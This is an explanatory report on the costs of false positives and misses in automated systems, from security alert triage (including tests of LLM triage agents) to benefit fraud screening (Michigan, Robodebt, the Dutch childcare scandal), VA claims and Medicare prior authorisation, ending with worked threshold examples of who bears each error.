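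However, alerts cluster, which changes this calculation. One attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts and two others produced the remaining 13, so the chance that a random alert would lead an analyst to a new attack was far below 1 in 10,000. But an analyst who looks at machines instead of single alerts has much better odds. During the large attack, one server set off 1,100 alerts in four hours, while machines averaged 0.14 over a period that long, and a single investigation of that server would have covered all 1,100.

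That attack also shows how late an alert can come. In November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, when the captured server began scanning other machines, and an analyst cut it off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues point out that the centre might have struggled to find the break-in at all if the intruder had stayed quiet.

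The tool raised no alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, so reviewing its alerts more carefully would not have caught them. In all four, the intruder had taken over a real user's account, and account owners or other outside parties noticed the problem. The tool is only one of the centre's sources, so the centre's overall detection rate was higher than the tool's.

### Alert fatigue

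Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from an interviewee's estimate of the share of false alarms, although the interviews suggested that most of these were benign triggers, meaning that legitimate activity had matched a detection rule. For example, one company sells furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts can't switch the rule off, because a real attack could use the same words.

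Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust caused by too many alarms like this. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of Target, a US retailer from which attackers stole customers' card data in 2013. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system. It detected the malicious software, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The researchers suggest that the team may have distrusted the alarm, though they can't show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

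A false alarm can do more harm than wasting time, because fatigue may cause someone to overlook a real one. In the Air Force example, the noisiest setting was cheapest on the assumption that staff acted on all 31 hits. If the extra alarms led them to overlook more than about 8% of those hits, the middle setting would be cheaper, and above about 16% even the quietest setting would be cheaper than the noisiest. Both thresholds assume that staff using the quieter settings overlook no hits. Ulvila and Gaffney's cost model leaves out fatigue, which Axelsson worried about, so their case for accepting low precision depends on how often false alarms lead staff to overlook real ones.

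Organisations can reduce the load without simply raising the threshold. Risk-based alerting scores each alert by what it concerns, so an alert from a server that controls logins counts for more than one from an ordinary computer. According to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), one centre that adopted it reported that the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported that its alerts fell by 80%. Organisations can also wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best waiting time, and in its simulations a simplified version of this approach did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals. But waiting gives an intruder more time, so it suits attacks that do their damage slowly.

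### Can AI sort the alerts?

Language models can now investigate alerts by searching logs, but how well they do it depends heavily on the agent's design. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks. They tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and each design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

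The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found some. The agents also didn't consistently look harder before dismissing an alert than before passing it to an analyst, even though a wrong dismissal is the more harmful error and nobody may look at the alert again. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse overall. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

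Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, because missing an attack is the worse mistake. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough to justify dismissal. AIDA made about twice as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts and cost about $0.11 per alert. In a second set of recordings, it missed one of 20 attack alerts.

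These tests are much easier than real work in one respect, because 18% of the alerts in the main test came from attacks. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would cut the Illinois centre's 13,800 alerts a day to about 160, which nine people could look at. The number might be higher in practice, since most attack alerts in the test came from scanning, much of which the centre would class as failed attacks. But the centre's last three successful attacks raised alerts on only three days in 19 months. So on almost all days, none of the 160 would be a successful attack, and the analysts would still face alert fatigue.

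Other tests of AI models have the same weakness. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 100 alerts, but half of them were real attacks. In a second set, it caught four of the five attacks, but five is too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security centre, where the researchers built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report. Analysts could use it during the last four months, and they reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they tried it. A person still closed every case. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, although this figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without the assistant. Cheaper reviews make more alarms worth reviewing. If the cost of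 a review falls from $20 to $12 and a miss still costs $10,000, a miss costs 833 times as much as a review, up from 500.

### When the software acts by itself

The university's assistant can read records but can't change anything, so a mistaken run only wastes an investigation. But when a detector can block connections or quarantine computers, its false alarms cut people off from their work, and they may not know why or whom to ask.

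The Illinois centre blocks some traffic automatically, using rules it designed to be conservative. Yet of the 6.5 million alerts the system handled this way, about 2.5 million, or 39%, turned out to be benign triggers. Many of these mistakes may have been minor, but a count of wrongful blocks doesn't show how much harm each one did. Blocking a hired tester's scan does little harm, but the centre also works with outside researchers, and blocking one of them in the middle of a project could set the work back by days.

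According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic action because they don't trust their alarms enough to risk disrupting the business. Target's system could have deleted the malicious files itself, but its security staff had turned that function off. This was a reasonable precaution given how often such systems are wrong, but it proved very expensive. Delay also does harm. The captured server in Illinois scanned other networks for almost three and a half hours before an analyst stopped it, and automatic isolation could have ended that within minutes.

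An organisation can set a low threshold for alerting an analyst and a much higher one for blocking, as Lee and colleagues' penalty implies. It can also keep the high blocking threshold for machines whose loss would do the most harm and let the software isolate an ordinary laptop more readily.

The largest risk is that the same mistake happens everywhere at once. An analyst who misjudges an alert affects one case, but a bad rule in a widely used security product can reach all its customers within hours. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the possible harm. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that a faulty software update from the security company affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Although the update was not a misclassification, a detector that wrongly quarantines a computer has much the same effect on its owner as an update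 that disables it.

The insurance firm Parametrix, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Affected companies lost $44 million on average, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Insurance was likely to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses. The outage disrupted a quarter of the 500 companies, including all the airlines and about three-quarters of the top banks and health care organisations, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). At $20 each, $5.4 billion would pay for 270 million alert reviews.

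### How much a missed attack can cost

Two attacks on British companies in 2025 show that an intrusion can cost far more than the $10,000 in the earlier example. Attackers struck the retailer Marks & Spencer around Easter, and it stopped taking online clothing orders for seven weeks (Retail Gazette, *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack*, 2026). Sharecast (2026) reported an estimated £300 million in lost operating profit, £131.3 million in related costs and a £100 million insurance payout. Operating profit before one-off items fell by only £166 million, from £984.5 million to £818.4 million (Marks & Spencer, *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026*, 2026), so insurance or growth elsewhere probably offset part of the loss.

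The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was larger. It stopped production at the company's UK factories for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that assesses such events, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), and DW reported that more than 5,000 organisations were affected. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack* gives the estimate's range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, excluding any ransom. The company was expected to bear a little over half, leaving several hundred million pounds to suppliers and others, whose own security software could not have prevented these losses.

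Neither loss can be traced to one alert that a detector should have raised. Stopping an attack takes more than noticing it, and most intrusions end far less badly. But rare disasters can dominate the average. Suppose that one missed intrusion in 100,000 leads to a loss of $2.5 billion. That would add $25,000 to the expected cost of each miss, raising a $10,000 estimate to $35,000 and the cost ratio from 500 to 1,750. An organisation that estimates the cost of a miss from its own recent incidents will usually leave out this risk, because it has probably never had such a disaster.

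A single false alarm is therefore low-stakes if the software only sends alerts. False alarms are not low-stakes when the software can shut down machines, and neither are missed intrusions on any network that a business or public service depends on.

### What changes when attackers use AI

Attackers can use language models too. Tsegai and colleagues mention that researchers have already used such models for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The same skills work without permission. AI could make attacks more frequent, more damaging or both, and the Air Force example shows why the difference between frequency and damage matters to a defender.

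Suppose first that AI makes intrusions ten times as common, so there are 430 in a day instead of 43. At the same setting, the detector would catch 310 and miss 120, still with 99 false alarms. Precision would rise from 24% to 76%, so analysts would find the alarms more believable, but the cost of the misses would rise from about 6,000 units to 60,000. The threshold for acting on a calibrated probability would stay at 0.2%, but the detector's probabilities would now be too low and would need correcting for the new base rate.

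If AI instead makes each intrusion ten times as damaging, the cost of missed intrusions again rises to about 60,000 units, but the threshold should fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Many alerts that were not worth a person's time would then be worth checking.

AI might also mostly add failed attacks. These already made up 27% of the Illinois centre's alerts, and more of them would give analysts more work without changing the number of break-ins. Or AI might help intruders pass as legitimate users, as they did in the four attacks that the centre's alerts missed. If the detection rate in the Air Force example halved to 36%, misses would rise from 12 to about 28 and there would be fewer alarms.

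A security team can see from its alert queue when attacks become more frequent, whether or not they succeed. But the number of alerts doesn't change if attacks only become more damaging, and it falls if they become better hidden. A quiet queue is therefore poor evidence that the alert threshold is still right.

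## What do errors cost when automated systems help decide who gets benefits or medical care?

A false positive in a benefits system can cause a family to lose their income, be billed for money they don't owe, or both. In medical care, it can leave a patient in pain for weeks. Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have had to repay or compensate many thousands of people for such errors, and the Dutch bill runs to billions of euros. The Michigan and Australian systems followed fixed rules, so even simple software can make very expensive errors. Two current American programmes, for veterans' benefits and for Medicare, are harder to judge because the published figures measure different things.

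### Three benefit scandals

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. One rule spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no employee had reviewed.

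The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12% interest, and it took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were wrong, though some of those claimants may have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

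The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after almost two years, and refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. The refunds and settlement together come to less than $1,000 per wrongful finding.

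Australia's government made a similar mistake with averages on a much larger scale. Its scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, began with a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It also used fixed rules, comparing the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records. The tax records gave income for the year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then correctly claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Recipients had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years before, or the department would calculate a debt from the average.

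Robodebt has no ordinary error rate, because averaged income alone could never lawfully prove a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had questioned the use of averages in 2014, before the scheme began. A tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017, but the government kept using it until November 2019. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. By its account, Robodebt saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to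 run, suspend and unwind. Besides the refunds, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement and, in September 2025, a further A$475 million.

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved machine learning. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked entitlement later. From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications staff should examine, and it treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff made the decisions without knowing why the model had picked a case. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

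The model was only one cause of the harm. The tax authority also cut off whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. It applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some of these practices began years before the risk model, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee described the results in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

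Almost 70,000 parents have applied for compensation, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, who each receive at least €30,000. Official estimates of the total cost have passed €7 billion, or more than €150,000 for each recognised parent. This total also includes debt relief, further damages, help for children and a large administrative operation. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children from affected families who had gone into care, but it could not show that the benefit decisions were the cause.

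Governments spent under $1,000 on repair for each wrongful finding in Michigan and over €150,000 for each Dutch parent. This difference mostly reflects what courts and politicians agreed to pay, so spending on repair is a poor measure of the harm. An organisation that used Michigan's payments to estimate the cost of a false positive would leave out most of what a bankruptcy or a lost home costs a family.

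### Veterans' benefits

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automation in two ways. One system uses fixed rules to grant monthly payments to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. It scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies the rules. If a claim meets them all, the system can approve it, authorise the payment and write the letter without staff involvement. Otherwise, the claim goes to staff. The software cannot refuse a claim by itself, so its typical error is to pay someone who does not qualify.

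The department's inspector general examined a sample of 160 of these grants (VA OIG, *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, 2026). By a cautious estimate, at least 2% of about 8,100 grants between September 2023 and August 2024 had legal errors that led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. The central estimates were 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million, which is about $16,000 for each affected decision. However, the central estimates rest on only nine errors in the sample, and the 90% confidence interval for the number of decisions runs from 124 to 713.

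Some of these payments were too high and others too low. The system granted benefits for deaths unrelated to military service and failed to check whether some claimants were eligible. It also used wrong start dates and left out extra money for survivors who needed a caregiver, so a survivor can lose money even when the system approves the claim.

The 2% figure covers only errors that affected payments. VA OIG found legal or procedural faults in nearly all the decisions or letters, although the evidence supported most of the grants. The law requires VA to tell claimants what evidence it considered and which facts it decided in their favour. At least 7,000 notices left out those favourable findings, which normally bind VA if it looks at the claim again. The omission may never matter to a survivor who receives the right amount, but it could make their case harder to argue in a later dispute.

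One of these faults lasted for years after a VA analyst reported, in April 2020, that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Officials closed the report the same month without changing the system, because they thought the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement. The inspector general found the same fault in the decisions from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors in 20 decisions from autumn 2025. VA's quality checks on automated decisions looked mainly at whether the outcome was right, so they did not cover everything the law required in a letter. In its reply, VA maintained that the decisions comply with all legal requirements, but it agreed to revise the checks and improve the letters.

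VA's other main system, Automated Decision Support, uses machine learning to help staff with disability claims. It finds evidence and shows which requirements for a benefit a veteran appears to meet. An employee then decides the claim. According to a former VA official quoted by The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, gathering and understanding evidence used to take about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Automating that work could make the process much faster.

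The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress in spring 2026 that AI was helping it process claims faster. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* reports that the average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days. Officials put accuracy at more than 94%, the highest in two years. Tim Kennedy, a Democratic congressman, replied that this figure was for individual issues within claims, and that only 83.31% of whole claims were correct.

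Both figures can be right because a veteran may claim for several conditions, and VA decides each as a separate issue. If a claim has three issues and each decision has an independent 94% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or 83%. Officials prefer the issue rate because it shows where mistakes occur, but a veteran needs the rate for whole claims to know how likely a decision letter is to contain a mistake. U.S. Medicine, a publication for federal health workers, reports that VA processed three million claims in the 2025 fiscal year. At 83.31% accuracy, about 500,000 of them would contain at least one error, though neither rate measures how large the errors are.

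Later reporting is less favourable. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes veterans left without benefits by denials, inaccurate decisions and long appeals. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) reports that VA employees blame the automated tool’s mistakes for errors, delays and denials. The table compares the measures behind each claim about the VA.

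| Claim | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 141 days down to 81 | Average time to process a claim | Whether the decision was right |
| More than 94% accuracy | Individual issues decided correctly | How many veterans had an error somewhere in their claim |
| 83.31% accuracy | Whole claims with every issue correct | How much money each error involved |
| Payment errors in at least 2% of decisions | Automated grants of death benefits | Disability claims and wrongful refusals |
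| Employees' reports of errors | Ways in which the tool can mislead staff or delay a claim | How often this happens across all claims |

None of these figures isolates the effect of the machine learning tool. The inspector general studied a different system, and the accuracy rates cover the combined work of staff and software. Average accuracy could also rise even if the tool caused new mistakes in particular kinds of claim. The most useful test would compare similar claims that staff handled with and without the tool, and count the errors that changed a payment.

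Veterans who are owed money also benefit from getting it 60 days sooner. If a wrongful refusal leads to 600 days of appeals, saving 60 days on every valid claim would reduce total waiting time as long as wrongful refusals rose by less than 10 percentage points. But everyone would share the small gain, while a few people would go without income for much longer. The calculation also leaves out veterans who never appeal and so never get the money.

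### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. People in traditional Medicare have rarely needed prior authorisation, which is an insurer's approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring it more often in six states under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or misuse, including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

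Technology companies review the requests. CMS invited them to use AI and machine learning, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that little is known about the systems they use. A wrongful denial is a false positive, and so is a delay to treatment that Medicare should cover, for as long as the delay lasts.

A doctor can skip the request, treat the patient and submit a claim, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, a doctor whose request is refused may resubmit it as often as needed and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The existing appeals process applies only once Medicare has denied a claim. Doctors generally submit claims after treatment, so someone usually has to provide the treatment without knowing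 whether Medicare will pay before anyone can formally appeal.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, an appropriately licensed clinician working for the company must review every request before the company refuses it, so software alone cannot issue a denial. The regional contractor that pays Medicare's claims then follows the company's decision. The clinician's review may involve little independent judgement, however, since a person who sees a machine's recommendation may simply accept it.

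The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request or claim. For a refused request, CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. A company can earn only one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. It earns nothing if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. CMS reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions, but EFF found in CMS records that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

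#### Delays and denials

CMS expects an answer within three days for routine care and one day for urgent care, but many requests took far longer. EFF sued for the agency's records and found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell published figures from Washington state hospitals in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*.

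| State | Reported problem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients, according to a CMS letter of 27 February | Hanson |
| Ohio | Online portal still not working on 5 February, a month after the original deadline | Hanson |
| Washington | Replies after 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals | Cantwell |
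| Washington | Procedures that used to take about two weeks taking four to eight, in a survey of 16 hospitals | Cantwell |

Much of this delay did not come from wrong predictions. About a month before the launch, the Ohio company told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A medical provider there still reported cases waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes with a decision. Delay can therefore harm patients in the same way as a false positive, even when every request is due to be approved, because a doctor may be unwilling to go ahead without an answer.

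The effect on individual patients can be severe. Cantwell describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose doctor recommended a spinal injection for severe back pain. The company refused the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime, he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider turned him down while the appeal was pending. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports a less severe case. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours travelling for an injection that used to take one trip, and his clinic then asked him to return to fill in a form.

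These accounts don't establish how common such harm is. Hospitals and doctors earn money from the treatments, and Cantwell opposes the pilot. Hanson notes that CMS's letters confirm the backlogs but don't show whether patients lost necessary care.

The denial figures are also hard to interpret. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which handles Washington, refused more than it approved. In Texas, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after review by a physician. So 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first were eventually approved. Some of those 22 may have initially lacked a document, in which case the first refusal wasn't necessarily the company's error, but the patient still had to wait.

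A final refusal rate of 16% would not be unusual for traditional Medicare. In 2024 it refused 22.9% of requests for the few services that already needed prior authorisation, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. But those services were different from WISeR's, and some were chosen because many requests were for cosmetic treatment. Comparing refusal rates therefore can't establish whether WISeR's companies are too strict. That would take an independent review of a random sample of their refusals and approvals.

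#### The agency's reply and the savings

CMS says WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. To prevent wrongful refusals, CMS relies on clinicians' reviews, unlimited resubmissions, audits and the companies' loss of payment after a successful appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says some early delays occurred because requests had to go through the regional claims contractors until the companies' portals opened. This route could take longer than 72 hours. CMS also demanded a corrective plan from the Ohio company and threatened to withhold its payments. The New Jersey company took "full responsibility" for its backlog, while the Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical reviews.

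Part of the dispute over delays may come from how they are measured. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) covers a letter from lawmakers who wanted more evidence about delays. The agency's turnaround of one to three days appears to end when the company makes its decision, but the patient must wait until the doctor receives that decision and can book the procedure. If a company decides in three days and sends the letter three weeks later, the agency could still record a three-day turnaround even though the patient waited almost a month.

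But WISeR may also have prevented some wasteful treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which suggests that the requirement caused the drop. However, the drop includes treatments that would have done little good, treatments that patients needed, and treatments that were only delayed. The study's totals don't separate these groups, although the consequences differ for each.

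Most of the patients who face the delays receive treatments that account for little of the spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) found that Medicare spent $12.3 billion nationwide on the covered services in 2024, including $10.3 billion on skin substitutes. Only 9.3% of the patients received skin substitutes, while 86% received treatment for orthopaedic pain. CMS introduced fixed prices for skin substitutes on the day WISeR began, and expects these to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. At 2024 levels, that would leave about $3 billion of spending nationwide for prior authorisation to reduce, and the pilot covers only six states. KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, since about 207,500 people in those states had used the services in 2024. CMS may add more services and states later. According to EFF, CMS considered cancer treatment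 and air ambulances in its early planning documents. A delay of several weeks in those services could do far more harm than it does to most of the current patients.

### What appeals reveal about private Medicare plans

Private insurers run an alternative to traditional Medicare called Medicare Advantage, in which almost all members need prior authorisation for some services. According to KFF's analysis of the insurers' reports for 2024, insurers made 52.8 million determinations and refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

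These figures are not specific to AI, since insurers may use software, staff or both, and the data do not distinguish between them. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a serious condition or a doctor with time to help. Appealed cases are therefore not a random sample of refusals, and the figures do not show that 80.7% of all refusals were wrong.

Appeal results are weak evidence of the overall error rate. About 470,000 refusals went to appeal, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them at least in part, or 9.3% of all refusals. If every refusal had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3% to about 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals insurers would have reversed. A reversal is also not always proof of a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document.

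The reversal rate also varied widely by insurer, from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won only 28.7% of those appeals, so a low appeal rate does not always come with a high success rate. An insurer that reverses almost every refusal it reconsiders therefore has good reason to check the ones nobody challenged.

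Refusals may have become more common since then. A later KFF analysis, reported in 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026), found that insurers refused 12% to 18% of standard requests in 2025, depending on the type of plan. This range is not directly comparable with the 7.7% because it includes other kinds of insurance and counts only standard requests.

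Even a successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm of a refusal. The insurer can approve the treatment, but the patient has already spent weeks in pain, the doctor has spent time on the appeal, and the condition may have worsened. An organisation that recorded every reversed refusal as a corrected error that did no harm would miss these effects.

### Why these errors became so expensive

A family that depends on a benefit has little other money when the payments stop. A household that loses $300 a week may have to borrow at high interest or fall behind on rent, so its losses can exceed the missing payments. If the agency eventually pays the $3,000 it owes, that does not compensate the family for the interest or reverse an eviction.

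A wrongful debt is worse than a wrongful refusal of the same amount, because it takes away money the person already had. In Michigan, a claimant who had received $5,000 could have to repay it and owe another $20,000 in penalties, before interest, so a false positive could cost five times the benefit in dispute. Under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, a small discrepancy could similarly lead to a demand to repay a whole year's money.

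Putting the burden of proof on claimants added to the harm. Australians had to find old payslips to disprove debts based on averaged income, and Dutch parents had to document childcare costs from earlier years. Michigan treated failure to answer a questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding, even if the claimant never saw it. In WISeR, a doctor must show that the treatment meets Medicare's criteria, usually while the patient waits. VA's system for death benefits has a safer default for claimants because it sends cases that fail its rules to staff instead of refusing them. Uncertain evidence does less harm if payments continue while someone checks it.

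Late discovery increases both the number of victims and the harm to each. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly stops 50 households' benefits each week, spread evenly over the week, and each household loses $300 a week until someone finds the fault. After four weeks, the total loss is $120,000. After 100 weeks, roughly as long as Michigan's automated findings continued, it is $75 million. The loss is 625 times as large after 25 times as long because new households keep joining those already losing money. Successful appeals would reduce the total, but interest and penalties would increase it.

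Agencies can miss such faults for so long because many victims do not complain. Some never see the notice, some assume that the official calculation is right, and others can't face the paperwork. In Medicare Advantage, nobody appealed against 88.5% of refusals. An analyst in a security centre who investigates a false alarm usually discovers the mistake within minutes, but a benefits agency may never discover that it has refused an honest claimant unless it checks a random sample of its decisions, including unchallenged ones.

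## Who pays for each error, and how does that distort the choice?

An organisation that counts only its own losses will usually set the wrong threshold. It will flag too many cases if its false positives mostly hurt other people, and too few if its false negatives do. Lawsuits, fines and insurance can make the organisation pay for some of this harm, but as of December 2026 they often don't when a benefit is wrongly stopped or a job application is wrongly rejected.

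### One benefit screen, three verdicts

Suppose an agency uses software to screen 100,000 benefit claims, 2% of which are fraudulent (all the numbers are invented). The software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. That makes 1,600 correct flags, 4,900 false ones and 400 missed frauds. Each missed fraud costs the agency €3,000, each false flag costs it €100 in staff time, and correct decisions cost nothing.

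On these figures, the agency should flag any claim with more than a 3.2% chance of fraud, which is 100 / (100 + 3,000). If it checked nothing, the 2,000 frauds would cost it €6 million. With the software, the missed frauds cost €1.2 million and the false flags €490,000, so the agency saves €4.3 million.

Those figures leave out the cost to claimants. Suppose the agency stops paying as soon as the software flags a claim, and an honest claimant loses €4,000 on average through loan interest, late fees and other effects of having no income. A false flag now costs €4,100 in total, and the threshold rises to 58%. The 4,900 false flags cost €20.1 million, more than three times as much as all the fraud. Together, the agency and the claimants are €15.3 million worse off than with no checks.

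The agency could instead keep paying until a staff member has checked the flagged claim. An honest claimant might then lose only the equivalent of €200, mostly in time and worry, and the software would be worth using again.

| Costs counted | Cost of a false flag | Threshold | Total cost of errors | Compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's only | €100 | 3.2% | €1.69 million | €4.31 million better |
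| Everyone's, if payments stop at once | €4,100 | 57.7% | €21.29 million | €15.29 million worse |
| Everyone's, if payments continue during the check | €300 | 9.1% | €2.67 million | €3.33 million better |

The last row leaves out the money that fraudsters collect before the agency checks them. But the saving would disappear only if the agency lost about €2,080 to each of the 1,600 fraudsters it catches.

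The software makes the same mistakes in every row, and about one flag in four is correct. The cheapest detector setting in the Air Force intrusion example had almost the same precision, and there answering every alarm was clearly worthwhile. A system does better than no checks only if its precision is higher than its threshold. That threshold was 0.2% for the intrusion detector, but it is 58% for the benefit screen if payments stop at once. At its present setting, the screen breaks even when a false flag costs an honest claimant about €880. A higher setting might also make it worthwhile, if the software can identify some claims that are more likely than not to be fraudulent.

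An agency that considers only its own budget has no reason to look for that higher setting. If a claim has a 10% chance of fraud, flagging it saves the agency €210 on average (€300 of expected fraud less €90 of expected staff time) but costs honest claimants an average of €3,600. When the chance of fraud is between 3.2% and 58%, the agency gains on average from flagging a claim, but claimants lose more than the agency gains.

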